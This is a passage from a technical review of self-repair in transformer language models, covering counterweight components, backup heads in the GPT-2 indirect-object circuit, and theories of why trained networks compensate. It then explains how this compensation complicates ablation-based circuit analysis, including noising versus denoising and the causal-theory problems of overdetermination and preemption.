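The formula explains how the two readings can seem to conflict over the same component. Take own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5. In the intact model, the contribution is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and an experimenter would call the component inactive. At dose 0 it contributes 0.5, and at dose −1 it contributes 1.0. It looks like a backup that switches on, yet its slope never changes. This case is an inference from the formula rather than a component that Ahmad and colleagues measured, but some of their fitted values come close to it:

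| Component | own | γ | Intact (+1) | Signal removed (0) | Signal reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Neuron 4907 in Mistral's layer 24 | 0.095 | −0.093 | 0.002 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| Part of head 22.20 in Mistral | 0.302 | −0.083 | 0.219 | 0.302 | 0.385 |
| Neuron 13033 in Qwen2.5's layer 27 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |

The last three columns follow from the fitted lines. The first Mistral neuron has almost no effect in the intact model, so it could be mistaken for a dormant backup. The part of head 22.20 already supports the right verdict in the intact model, and its support grows as the verdict neurons' signal weakens. Both are counterweights, although neither opposes the verdict in the intact model. "Already pushing back" therefore has to mean pushing against the earlier component's signal, which a part can do while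 still helping the answer overall.

The Qwen neuron opposes the verdict, but most of its opposition does not depend on the verdict neurons. Removing their signal reduces the opposition by 1.162 and leaves 1.790. Ahmad and colleagues emphasize that the counterweights they feature eventually change sign and support the verdict. For many components, this change of sign requires more than natural damage. The researchers found the dose at which the contribution crosses zero for 53 components, and for 32 of them it was beyond −1.

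Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a real switch, meaning a component that has a slope near zero while the model is intact and becomes active only after an ablation. They chose their 81 components for an obvious connection to words for truth or falsity, so they would have missed a backup without one. They measured one task at one position, the token just before the verdict, and don't know whether the pattern holds for other tasks.

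### What dose an ordinary ablation gives

Zero, mean and resample ablation all set a component to some value v, so each gives a dose. The dose depends on the component's values on the statement and its partner, so the experimenter doesn't choose it. The table shows this for a made-up neuron with an average value of 1. Its value is 4 on statement A and −2 on A's partner. On statement B it is 3, and on B's partner it is 2.

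| Ablation | Value v | Dose for statement A | Dose for statement B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.33 | −5 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Resample, from one other statement | 4 | +1 | +3 |
| Resample, from a different one | −2 | −1 | −9 |

For statement A, mean ablation removes exactly the neuron's information about the verdict. Zero ablation removes that information and adds some favoring the wrong verdict. One resampled value changes nothing, and the other fully reverses the signal. For statement B, the same four interventions give extreme doses, because the neuron's activation hardly differs between B and its partner, and the formula divides by that difference.

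If the reference set contains equal numbers of true and false statements, mean ablation gives a dose of about 0 on average, but Ahmad and colleagues measured doses as far from zero as 5.1 for individual pairs. Resample ablation from such a set gives a dose of roughly +1 or −1, with about equal probability. If the dose took exactly those values with equal probability, its variance would be 1, but the study measured variances between 1.35 and 2.48.

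This could account for some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair. If a component has a slope of −0.5 and the dose varies with a standard deviation of 1.5, the component's contribution varies with a standard deviation of 0.75, even though it responds the same way each time. Ahmad and colleagues did not check whether this explains the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found. Checking would be difficult because the dose is defined only for pairs with opposite answers, and ordinary text doesn't come in such pairs.

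### The same test on the name movers

To see whether the law holds for components that other researchers had chosen, Ahmad and colleagues applied it to the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. They paired each sentence with a copy in which the two names trade places, and gave graded doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ten heads of the circuit lie in later layers and can respond. This time a head had to pass two tests, a slope reliably different from zero and a response without strong curvature. Seven of the ten passed:

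| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative head | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Counted as a backup here | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative head | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
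| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

All seven heads are counterweights, including head 10.0, the third name mover. Head 10.7, the copy-suppressing head, has the steepest slope, seven times that of the next head. Four of the original backup heads also follow the law, so at least in these heads, the apparent switching on of a backup is consistent with a coupling that already existed.

Head 11.10's response first falls and then rises as the dose changes. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that head 10.7 was responsible, since 11.10 responds to the name movers largely through it. When they repeated the experiment, giving 10.7 the same doses as the name movers, 11.10's response curve became almost perfectly straight and its slope nearly quadrupled. A bent curve is therefore weak evidence for a switch, because an intermediate component that changes at the same time can also bend it.

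Heads 10.1 and 10.6 have slopes indistinguishable from zero, yet Wang and colleagues identified both as backups by removing the name movers. They replaced the whole output of three name movers with averages, whereas the dose scale varies only the part of two heads' output that differs between the paired sentences. A backup that responds to the part common to both sentences would show up in their experiment but not on the dose scale. The dose scale might therefore miss some of the components that best fit the idea of a dormant backup.

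The count of seven also depends on the method. With another way of choosing the replacement values, all ten heads passed. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact run out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer passed, and a head in layer 8, which the intervention can't affect, now did. The finding that later heads mostly push against the name movers is more reliable than the exact number.

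### Easing suppression can't account for all repair

When a component that suppresses the answer relaxes, it can restore at most the amount it was subtracting, unless its contribution changes sign. Gupta and colleagues measured this limit in GPT-2 XL, where the suppressing heads lowered the correct name's lead by 0.41 logits in the intact model. That is less than half of the 0.97 logits that the network restored after losing ten name-copying heads.

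The Pythia models vary more. In the experiment that did roughly equal damage to each, Pythia-410M recovered 0.58 logits from its two suppressing heads, about three quarters of the direct loss. In Pythia-1B the two heads suppressed slightly more than before, and in Pythia-1.4B they hardly changed. Both models still restored the entire loss, almost all of it through other heads that increased their contributions.

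These results show that reduced suppression isn't the only source of repair, but they don't show that the other heads switched on. Gupta and colleagues classified heads as suppressing or not mainly by their weights, whereas a counterweight is defined by its slope. A head that already supports the right name can still have a negative slope, like the part of head 22.20 in the Mistral model. Deciding between the two readings would require measuring these heads at several levels of damage.

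Gupta and colleagues came close to this when they removed ten name-copying heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As they removed more heads, the net contribution of the other components rose, and the suppression eased until almost none was left. This looks more like a graded response than a single switch. However, the curves combine many components and average over a thousand prompts, so they could hide a series of small switches.

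A second experiment shows that suppressing heads and backup heads respond to the damage in different ways. Gupta and colleagues blocked the name-copying heads' output from reaching selected later heads, while the rest of the network still received it. The suppressing heads suppressed less, as they would after a full ablation. The backup heads in these models contributed about the same on average, or slightly less, so they evidently need changes elsewhere in the network to respond. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the name movers' output directly lowers the backup heads' attention to the copied name. A standing slope can exist in either case, but if it runs through intermediate components, comparing the weights of just two components may miss it.

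### Neighboring layers that partly cancel each other

The clearest evidence that later parts push back in undamaged runs comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that neighboring layers oppose each other in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). The cosine similarity averages about −0.2, typically falls between −0.3 and −0.15, and reaches −0.4. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the network. Layers further apart do not oppose each other on average.

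When two neighboring layers write in opposite directions, the opposition depends on what the first layer wrote at that particular token. Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the layers instead have a fixed tendency to oppose each other, whatever the text. They compared one layer's output at one token with the next layer's output at a different token. The average similarity was then only −0.004, too small for a fixed tendency to explain the opposition.

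In Patrawala and colleagues' causal test, the opposition grew as more of the first layer's output reached the second, which resembles the dose experiments. At very high amounts the opposition began to weaken, much as the counterweights' responses flatten at extreme doses. When none of the output arrived, the second layer reversed, which erasure alone can't explain because there was nothing left to erase. In terms of Ahmad and colleagues' formula, the second layer behaves as if it had a positive "own" term and a steeper negative slope, though this comparison is an inference because the two studies measured different quantities. Patrawala and colleagues caution that the reversal may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

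They also estimated the second layer's response without removing anything, by calculating how its output would change if its input changed very slightly along a given direction in the residual stream. A coefficient of −1 means the layer cancels the change completely, 0 means it leaves the change alone, and 0.5 means it adds half as much again.

Patrawala and colleagues then looked at the fifty directions in which the first layer's output was strongest, which together account for at least 15 percent of its variance. Where neighboring layers opposed each other, the coefficients clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the second layer removed some of what the first layer wrote and strengthened other parts. Where they didn't, the coefficients clustered around 0. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit the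 context, but they didn't test this.

A coefficient of −1 in an intact run shows that a layer was already opposing its predecessor, because nothing had been ablated. It is less certain whether this opposition contributes to self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues measured the direction of whole output vectors, not how much of any answer's logit the network restores. A layer could cancel most of what its predecessor wrote without affecting the answer, if the cancelled part was irrelevant to it.

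The pattern is missing from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout may be the reason, since both designs include it.

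## Why trained networks compensate

McGrath and colleagues were surprised that a network can compensate for losing attention heads, because nobody removes heads in ordinary use and the parameters that make compensation possible therefore seem wasted. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token, so compensation must either have helped with prediction at some stage or be a side effect of something else.

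### Dropout and accidental damage in training

The first guess was that networks develop backups because of dropout. Wang and colleagues suggested this for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI trained with dropout. A network that depends on a single component for an answer is likely to get that answer wrong whenever dropout disables the component, so backups would be useful during training.

Dropout is not necessary for a model to learn to compensate. The Chinchilla model compensates, and its training used neither dropout nor the related methods that skip whole layers at random. The Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, compensate too.

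Dropout could still increase the amount of compensation. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found that GPT-2 models withstand the loss of a layer better than Pythia models do, and they suspect dropout as one cause. But GPT-2 XL spreads its 1.5 billion parameters over 48 layers, while Pythia-1.4B has only 24, so deleting a layer from GPT-2 XL removes a smaller part of the model. The comparison can't separate this effect from that of dropout. Patrawala and colleagues did not find opposition between neighboring layers in GPT-2 or Phi, whose designs include dropout, so dropout may encourage one kind of compensation and discourage another. Training the same model with and without dropout would test its effect directly.

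McGrath and colleagues propose that training may damage networks even without dropout. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, a network with a substitute loses less performance. They call this "natural dropout" and present it as a conjecture. If it is right, networks trained with noisier weight updates would probably compensate more. They also mention superposition, in which a network packs more features into its vectors than the vectors have dimensions, as a possible alternative explanation, but they don't work out how it would produce repair.

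Saved versions of a model from different points in training can show when compensation appears. In OLMo 7B, the opposition between neighboring layers was absent 5 percent of the way through pretraining and visible at 21 percent. The network therefore learns this behavior, but the timing doesn't show whether it does so in response to broken components.

### Residual networks as ensembles

The architecture itself may provide some robustness. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a signal can bypass any layer. If x is the initial stream and f₁ and f₂ are two layers, the result is

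x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If the layers were linear, this would expand into four terms: x, f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₂(f₁(x)). Each term is a path through the network, and n layers give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting one layer removes half of them, but short paths are more likely to survive. In a 32-layer network, a path that uses four layers survives the deletion of a randomly chosen layer seven times out of eight. A network without these bypasses has only one path, and deleting any layer breaks it. Real layers aren't linear, so the path count is an idealization.

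Veit and colleagues introduced this view in 2016 for image-classification networks. According to McGrath and colleagues' summary, Veit's team found that such networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, that most of the effective paths are short, and that layers often don't depend on one another. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the networks withstood the deletion of layers even if their training had never skipped any, whereas networks without bypasses did not. That paper repeated the experiment on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised the prediction error.

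Lad and colleagues deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, then tested them on a million tokens from the Pile. The models retained 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Those figures can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it made the models assign nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. Lad and colleagues suspect that the first layer effectively extends the token encoding. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

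In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that the order of some operations doesn't matter. It would be easy to conclude that neighboring layers also do the same work, but Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, shows that this is a separate question. Garcia compared two interventions:

- Interchange: two layers trade places, and both still run.
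- Replacement: one layer's weights overwrite the other's, so the work of the overwritten layer is lost.

In GPT-2 medium, replacement was nearly harmless for 22 of the 23 neighboring pairs, with a KL divergence from the original predictions below 0.10. In Qwen3-8B, measured with a different setup, the average divergence over neighboring pairs was 1.13. Interchange did no more damage than replacement in any model Garcia tested, and in two Pythia models the gap between them grew during training. Trained layers can evidently compute different things even where their order matters little. The results also suggest that GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on backup heads, has unusually similar layers.

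*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) considers three possibilities for what the many middle layers contribute: each layer builds more abstract features from earlier ones, the layers refine the residual stream along a smooth path, or they act as an ensemble whose errors partly cancel. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers changed the stream's direction by similar small angles for 99.6 percent of tokens. In deeper Pythia models, each layer changed the direction less, which counts against the first possibility.

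If a model averages the outputs of ℓ layers whose errors are independent and have equal variance σ², the average has variance σ²/ℓ, so the part of the prediction error due to limited depth should be roughly proportional to 1/ℓ. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models and found that this part falls as 1/ℓ^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3. However, smooth refinement also gave an α near 1 in their small test networks until training had gone on long enough. Liu and colleagues favor averaging partly because the updates from neighboring layers were only weakly correlated, which doesn't fit smooth refinement. They describe this use of depth as inefficient but robust.

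An ensemble can explain why a model still works after damage, but not self-repair, which requires later parts of the network to respond to the loss. Suppose ten components each add 0.5 to the right answer's logit, and none responds to the others. Removing one lowers the logit from 5.0 to 4.5. The model probably still gives the right answer, but the logit has fallen by the removed component's full direct effect, so self-repair is zero. Lad and colleagues nonetheless cite self-repair as support for the ensemble view.

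### Later layers correcting the current guess

The iterative inference hypothesis does predict that later layers will respond to an ablation. McDougall and colleagues trace the hypothesis to a 2017 paper by Greff and colleagues, who proposed that successive layers keep updating the same features instead of computing new ones. In the version that Rushing and Nanda discuss, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final output, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error.

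A made-up network of three layers illustrates the consequences. The ideal logit is 10, and each layer adds half of whatever is still missing:

| Layer removed | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Layer 3 adds | Logit | Share of direct effect restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 8.75 | |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| Layer 2 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 50% |
| Layer 3 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 0% |

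The repair is incomplete, as it usually is in real models, and it shrinks toward the end of the network because fewer layers remain to respond. Layer 2 always adds 5 minus half of what layer 1 wrote, and no layer in the example switches on to make the repair. This makes layer 2 a counterweight in Ahmad and colleagues' sense. Iterative inference could therefore explain why such fixed couplings exist.

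The hypothesis could also resolve the puzzle about wasted capacity. Rushing and Nanda describe a task, such as copying a name, that several heads in different layers can perform. An earlier component writes a signal that the task needs doing. The first head that reads this signal does the task and probably writes a second signal that the task is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal remains in the residual stream and a later head responds to it. The later head would also be useful in an undamaged model whenever the earlier head fails to copy a name it should have copied.

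Rushing and Nanda looked for the "done" signal by running the model once, then running it again with a head's output added to the stream that the same head reads. Head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium had a smaller direct effect when they added three times its own output, and the reduction was proportional to the amount added. They call such heads self-repressing. Other heads became stronger, and some showed a mixture of the two. A head never reads its own output in a normal run, so the result bears on repair only if later heads that do the same task respond in the same way.

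In their second test, on the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backups began to copy names. The backups can therefore act on the same information as the name movers. The test doesn't show what normally stops them from copying, because using the earlier stream amounts to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between. The part of the name movers' output that lowers the backups' attention to the copied name could be a "done" signal, but McDougall and colleagues don't know what information it contains.

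Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. Previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to have substitutes, and some circuits depend on several specialized heads working in sequence, as the S-inhibition heads and name movers do in the Mary-and-John task. Repeating such a chain in many layers would use a lot of a model's capacity. Iterative inference may therefore apply to simple jobs near the output, such as copying a name, but not to the earlier steps they depend on.

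### A by-product of useful opposition

If some heads perform useful suppression, the compensation that comes through them could be a side effect. The suppression may help with calibration, which means keeping a model's confidence in line with how often it is right.

The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and the model favors one by a logit difference of 4. Raising the difference to 5 reduces the loss by 0.011 if the favored token is correct and increases it by 0.989 if it isn't. The change therefore lowers the average loss only if the favored token is correct more than 98.9 percent of the time. When several earlier heads all promote the same token, a later head that lowers that token's logit can improve predictions.

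McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 of GPT-2 small makes the model's predictions less concentrated on a few tokens, whereas most heads do the opposite. This is consistent with the head improving calibration, but they caution that the effect could be incidental. Their main alternative explanation is that the head corrects naive copying by earlier heads. Such copying may arise because many words are more likely to appear in a text once they have already appeared.

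Head 10.7's failure to suppress function words such as "of" and "the" is consistent with both calibration and the correction of naive copying. The model's output vectors for these words tend to be short, which may make it less confident in predicting them, so there would be little overconfidence to correct. One occurrence of "the" is also weak evidence that it will come next, so there would be no naive copying to correct.

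Dahiya and Blondin found that suppression developed after copying in three Pythia models, which favors the copying account, at least for the heads they studied. McDougall and colleagues point out, though, that a head may form for one reason and mainly do something else in the finished model.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the base versions of their four models responded to damage in the same way as the instruction-tuned versions, so instruction tuning isn't needed to produce counterweights.

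Measurements in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models showed that reduced suppression accounts for only part of the repair. The by-product explanation can account for more of it only if the components that add support after an ablation are also useful in the intact model. Many backup heads in GPT-2 small are, since they copy tokens on other inputs.

### States that no input produces

Ablation can combine internal signals in ways that no input would produce. The network never encountered such states in training, so its response may be erratic and serve no function. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose. They became more cautious when they found that the final normalization layer contributes to repair merely because ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream. They suspect that other cases of self-repair may have similarly uninteresting explanations.

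Ahmad and colleagues' graded experiments count against the idea that self-repair is entirely an artifact of this kind. If it were, it should disappear when interventions stay close to normal operation. Some of their doses pushed the verdict neurons to extreme values, but others kept them between the values they take on a true statement and on its false partner. Later components already responded within that natural range, roughly in proportion to the change. Many of the same components also responded to an unrelated disturbance, a learned change to the strengths of directions in the weights.

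This evidence is limited because giving one neuron a normal value doesn't make the whole state normal. During such an experiment, a verdict neuron may have the value it takes for "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" while the rest of the network is processing "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Patrawala and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring opposition between neighboring layers in unmodified runs, but they did not measure how much of an answer's logit that opposition would restore. The artifact explanation is most convincing for rescaling under zero ablation and least convincing for couplings that are already active without intervention.

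### Recovery from damaged inputs

Models do encounter damaged inputs in use, such as text with missing or misspelled words. If the same mechanisms handle damaged inputs and missing components, robustness to ablation would no longer look wasteful. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models recover from corrupted inputs. They regard this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

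In one experiment, small transformers without MLP layers learned to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8 from clean sequences only. They were then tested on new sequences in which some of the numbers were corrupted. The ten-layer model still gave the right continuation half the time when 40 percent of the numbers were corrupted. It recovered without having seen a corrupted sequence in training, which parallels the finding that compensation doesn't require dropout.

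To locate the recovery, Garg and Beck replaced the activations at single positions with those from a clean run and measured the change in the right answer's logit. In the first layer, replacing activations had about 20 times as much effect at corrupted positions as at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, clean positions had the larger effect, and near the end almost all of the effect was at the position that makes the prediction. Five pretrained models with one to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on questions in ordinary language.

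Removing all eight attention heads from one layer of the ten-layer model left its accuracy on corrupted sequences close to the original, averaged over the choice of layer. Recovery therefore doesn't usually depend on the heads of any one layer, although a single layer could matter without changing the average much. The result resembles those from layer deletion because removing every head from a layer without an MLP is equivalent to deleting the layer.

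A model can recover from a damaged input without using backups. In a long arithmetic sequence, every pair of consecutive numbers has the same difference, so a model can often work out the next number from the entries that remain. Ablating a name mover leaves the input intact but removes a component that would normally process it. Garg and Beck did not test whether the components that respond to a missing head also help with a damaged input.

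Further training on half-corrupted sequences let the ten-layer model tolerate 90 percent corruption, rather than 40 percent, before its accuracy fell to 50 percent. Its accuracy on clean sequences barely changed, from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. Clean training had not produced this extra robustness, even though the model could gain it with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests that the original robustness was incidental. Measuring self-repair before and after such training would show whether it increases along with robustness to corrupted input.

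## How compensation distorts the evidence for circuits

Researchers usually check an explanation of a model by testing whether removing the parts they think are important does a lot of damage and whether removing the others does little. As Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, both tests assume that removing one part has the same effect whether or not another part is present. Compensation breaks this assumption, because the damage then depends on which other parts remain to compensate.

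### Removing one part at a time

A primary component can look unimportant because the rest of the network makes up for its loss. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. For name mover 9.9, this lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. Eleven heads ranked above it, including several that merely help detect the repeated name. Rushing and Nanda consider an extreme case, in which a component has a large direct effect but the network compensates perfectly for its loss. They find it unclear whether to call such a component irrelevant, or important but compensated for.

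A backup can look irrelevant because it does little while the primary components work. Replacing the output of backup head 10.2 lowered the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the name movers were removed. Replacing the output of backup head 11.2 raised the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model, so the head seemed to hurt the task. Without the name movers, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 0.24.

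Whether a suppressing component looks harmful to the task can depend on what the other heads are doing. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of negative head 10.7, the logit difference rose by 1.25, so a researcher collecting the parts that support the right name would leave this head out. But once the name movers were removed, replacing 10.7's output lowered the logit difference by 0.27.

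Leaving out the suppressors also makes a circuit's score hard to interpret. Suppose a model's supporting components add 6 to the logit difference and its suppressors subtract 3, for a total of 3. A circuit with half the support and no suppressors also scores 3, so it looks perfectly faithful. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this an unsolved problem. Comparing the circuit's full output distribution with the model's using KL divergence would penalize deviations in either direction, but would also pick up changes unrelated to the task.

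A circuit can match the intact model but stop matching it once a researcher removes the same heads from both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they removed all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68, about 1.1 less. The completeness test compares these two cases, because a circuit run alone has no working heads left after it loses its own 26.

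With the circuit intact, removing the heads outside it lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so these heads help. With the circuit gone, removing them raises the logit difference by about 1.1, because they push the model toward the wrong name. They are therefore not acting as backups here, which tests on the intact model would not have revealed.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

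Whether an experiment reveals a redundant component depends on the run it starts from. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two procedures. Both use a clean prompt, such as the usual Mary-and-John sentence, and a corrupted prompt that differs from it in a crucial way, such as one with three unrelated names.

- Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and replaces one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. If the score drops, the model needed that component. This is resample ablation with a chosen prompt.
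- Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one component's clean output. If the answer comes back, that component was enough to restore it.

The two procedures are not mirror images, as a circuit with two inputs shows. Let inputs A and B both be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are.

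| Run | A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with B corrupted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with B restored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising the inputs of an OR gate one at a time reveals neither, because the input that stays clean keeps the output at 1. Denoising reveals both. For an AND gate, noising reveals both inputs and denoising reveals neither. In Heimersheim and Nanda's comparison, OR gates correspond to backup heads, and AND gates correspond to chains in which a later head depends on an earlier one.

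Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* analyzes what happens when such a method is applied to an OR gate with inputs A and B. If a greedy search removes A first, the output doesn't change, so the search discards A. Removing B now changes the output because A is gone, so the search keeps B. If the search had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients in the clean run miss both inputs. The circuit with a single input is perfectly faithful and smaller than the true one, so a search that rewards faithfulness and small size will favor it.

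If OR gates are common, repeated searches should return different circuits. The same paper ran several methods on GPT-2 small with 30 random seeds each and compared the resulting circuits. In one test, the circuits had about 1,000 connections. On the Mary-and-John task, circuits from a greedy search based on noising differed from one another by about 22 more connections than circuits from a search that used both procedures. For a method that learns which connections to keep, the excess was about 90. The connections it classified as OR inputs came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of backups.

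Even apart from AND gates, denoising can miss parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer recognizes the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back the answer, because its clean output already reflects what earlier parts computed on the clean prompt. The experiment therefore misses the head that supplied half of the neuron's input.

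### Measuring the disagreement

Real components rarely behave like pure gates, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far the two procedures disagree:

noising effect = clean score − score with the component corrupted

denoising effect = score with the component restored − corrupted score

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

The interaction is zero if a component contributes the same amount whatever the rest of the model is doing. It is negative if the component contributes less when the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt, and positive if it contributes more.

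| Component | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of an OR gate | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Input of an AND gate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input that simply adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Name mover 9.9 | 0.294 | 2.575 | −2.281 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of any head when measured by denoising. In the clean run, the interaction cancels 89 percent of that effect, and the head falls to twelfth place. The four of the eight backup heads that most resemble name movers fall from ranks 4–12 to ranks 15–128.

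Ranking heads by denoising instead would miss another part of the circuit. The nine heads that detect the repeated name all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them does by denoising. Their signal is useful only if other heads are processing the clean sentence at the same time.

A negative interaction does not show which other component makes a head less important. The four backups matter less in the clean run, but for three of them (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) this does not seem to be because the name movers are doing the same job. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers, the noising effect of each of these three heads changed by at most 0.02. Head 9.0 comes too early in the network to respond to the name movers, but 10.1 and 10.10 evidently depend on something else.

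### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have long known that removing one cause at a time can mislead. In the counterfactual theory that David Lewis formalized in 1973, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without that cause. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has adopted this theory along with its known problems.

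In the standard example of overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, or without Billy's, so the breaking depends on neither throw. Similarly, when both inputs to an OR gate are on, noising either one alone leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the breaking, but without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, which makes this a case of preemption. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and concludes that ordinary ablation would find the primary component but not its backup. That conclusion holds only if the backup doesn't fully compensate. If it does, ablating the primary component doesn't change the output,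 so ablation misses the primary component too.

The name movers fall somewhere between overdetermination and preemption. Their backups add a little to the correct name's score in the intact model, which is closer to overdetermination. They contribute more when the name movers are removed, which is closer to preemption. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components support the same answer, each usually adds to its score and so has a measurable effect of its own.

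Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality handles preemption by holding some facts fixed. If we keep fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes the general idea as allowing interventions that leave any chosen set of variables undisturbed. The paper also argues that the theory sometimes distinguishes preemption from overdetermination incorrectly.

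An experimenter can do the same in a neural network by holding any component at its output from the intact run. In Gong and colleagues' measurements of the Mary-and-John circuit, removing the three name movers lowers performance by 0.28 when everything else can respond and by 0.85 when the eight backups are held fixed. Holding every later component fixed gives the direct effect, 2.52. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The smallest measures how much worse the model does without the name movers, and the largest measures how much they contribute directly to the answer in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda's puzzle about the true effect of a repaired component comes from expecting one number to measure both.

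### How the replacement value changes the verdict

The value that an experimenter substitutes for a component's output can change the result as much as compensation does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the 26-head Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Substituting values from single sentences instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing outputs at every word instead of only at the words specified in the circuit's description. Averaging over more sentences raised the score. Cutting individual connections between components instead of replacing whole outputs, which best fits the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well over 100 percent.

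The average also hides large differences between sentences. On some, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, which can happen when that difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while differing from it on many individual sentences.

The researchers conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer, built by hand to report what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every text of a given length. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. Resample ablation replaces the information with an identical copy, which leaves the connection out of the circuit. Both circuits are correct for the task as each method defines it, since only zero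 ablation treats working out the position as part of the task.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage: deletion, which removes information the model needed, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. For example, a head's output from another sentence can raise the score of "Alice" in a sentence about Mary and John. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing the output with the constant that does the least damage. For the median head or MLP layer on the Mary-and-John task, it did 11 percent of the damage of zero ablation, 18 percent of that of resample ablation and 33 percent of that of mean ablation. These results suggest that most of the damage measured by the standard methods comes from spoofing.

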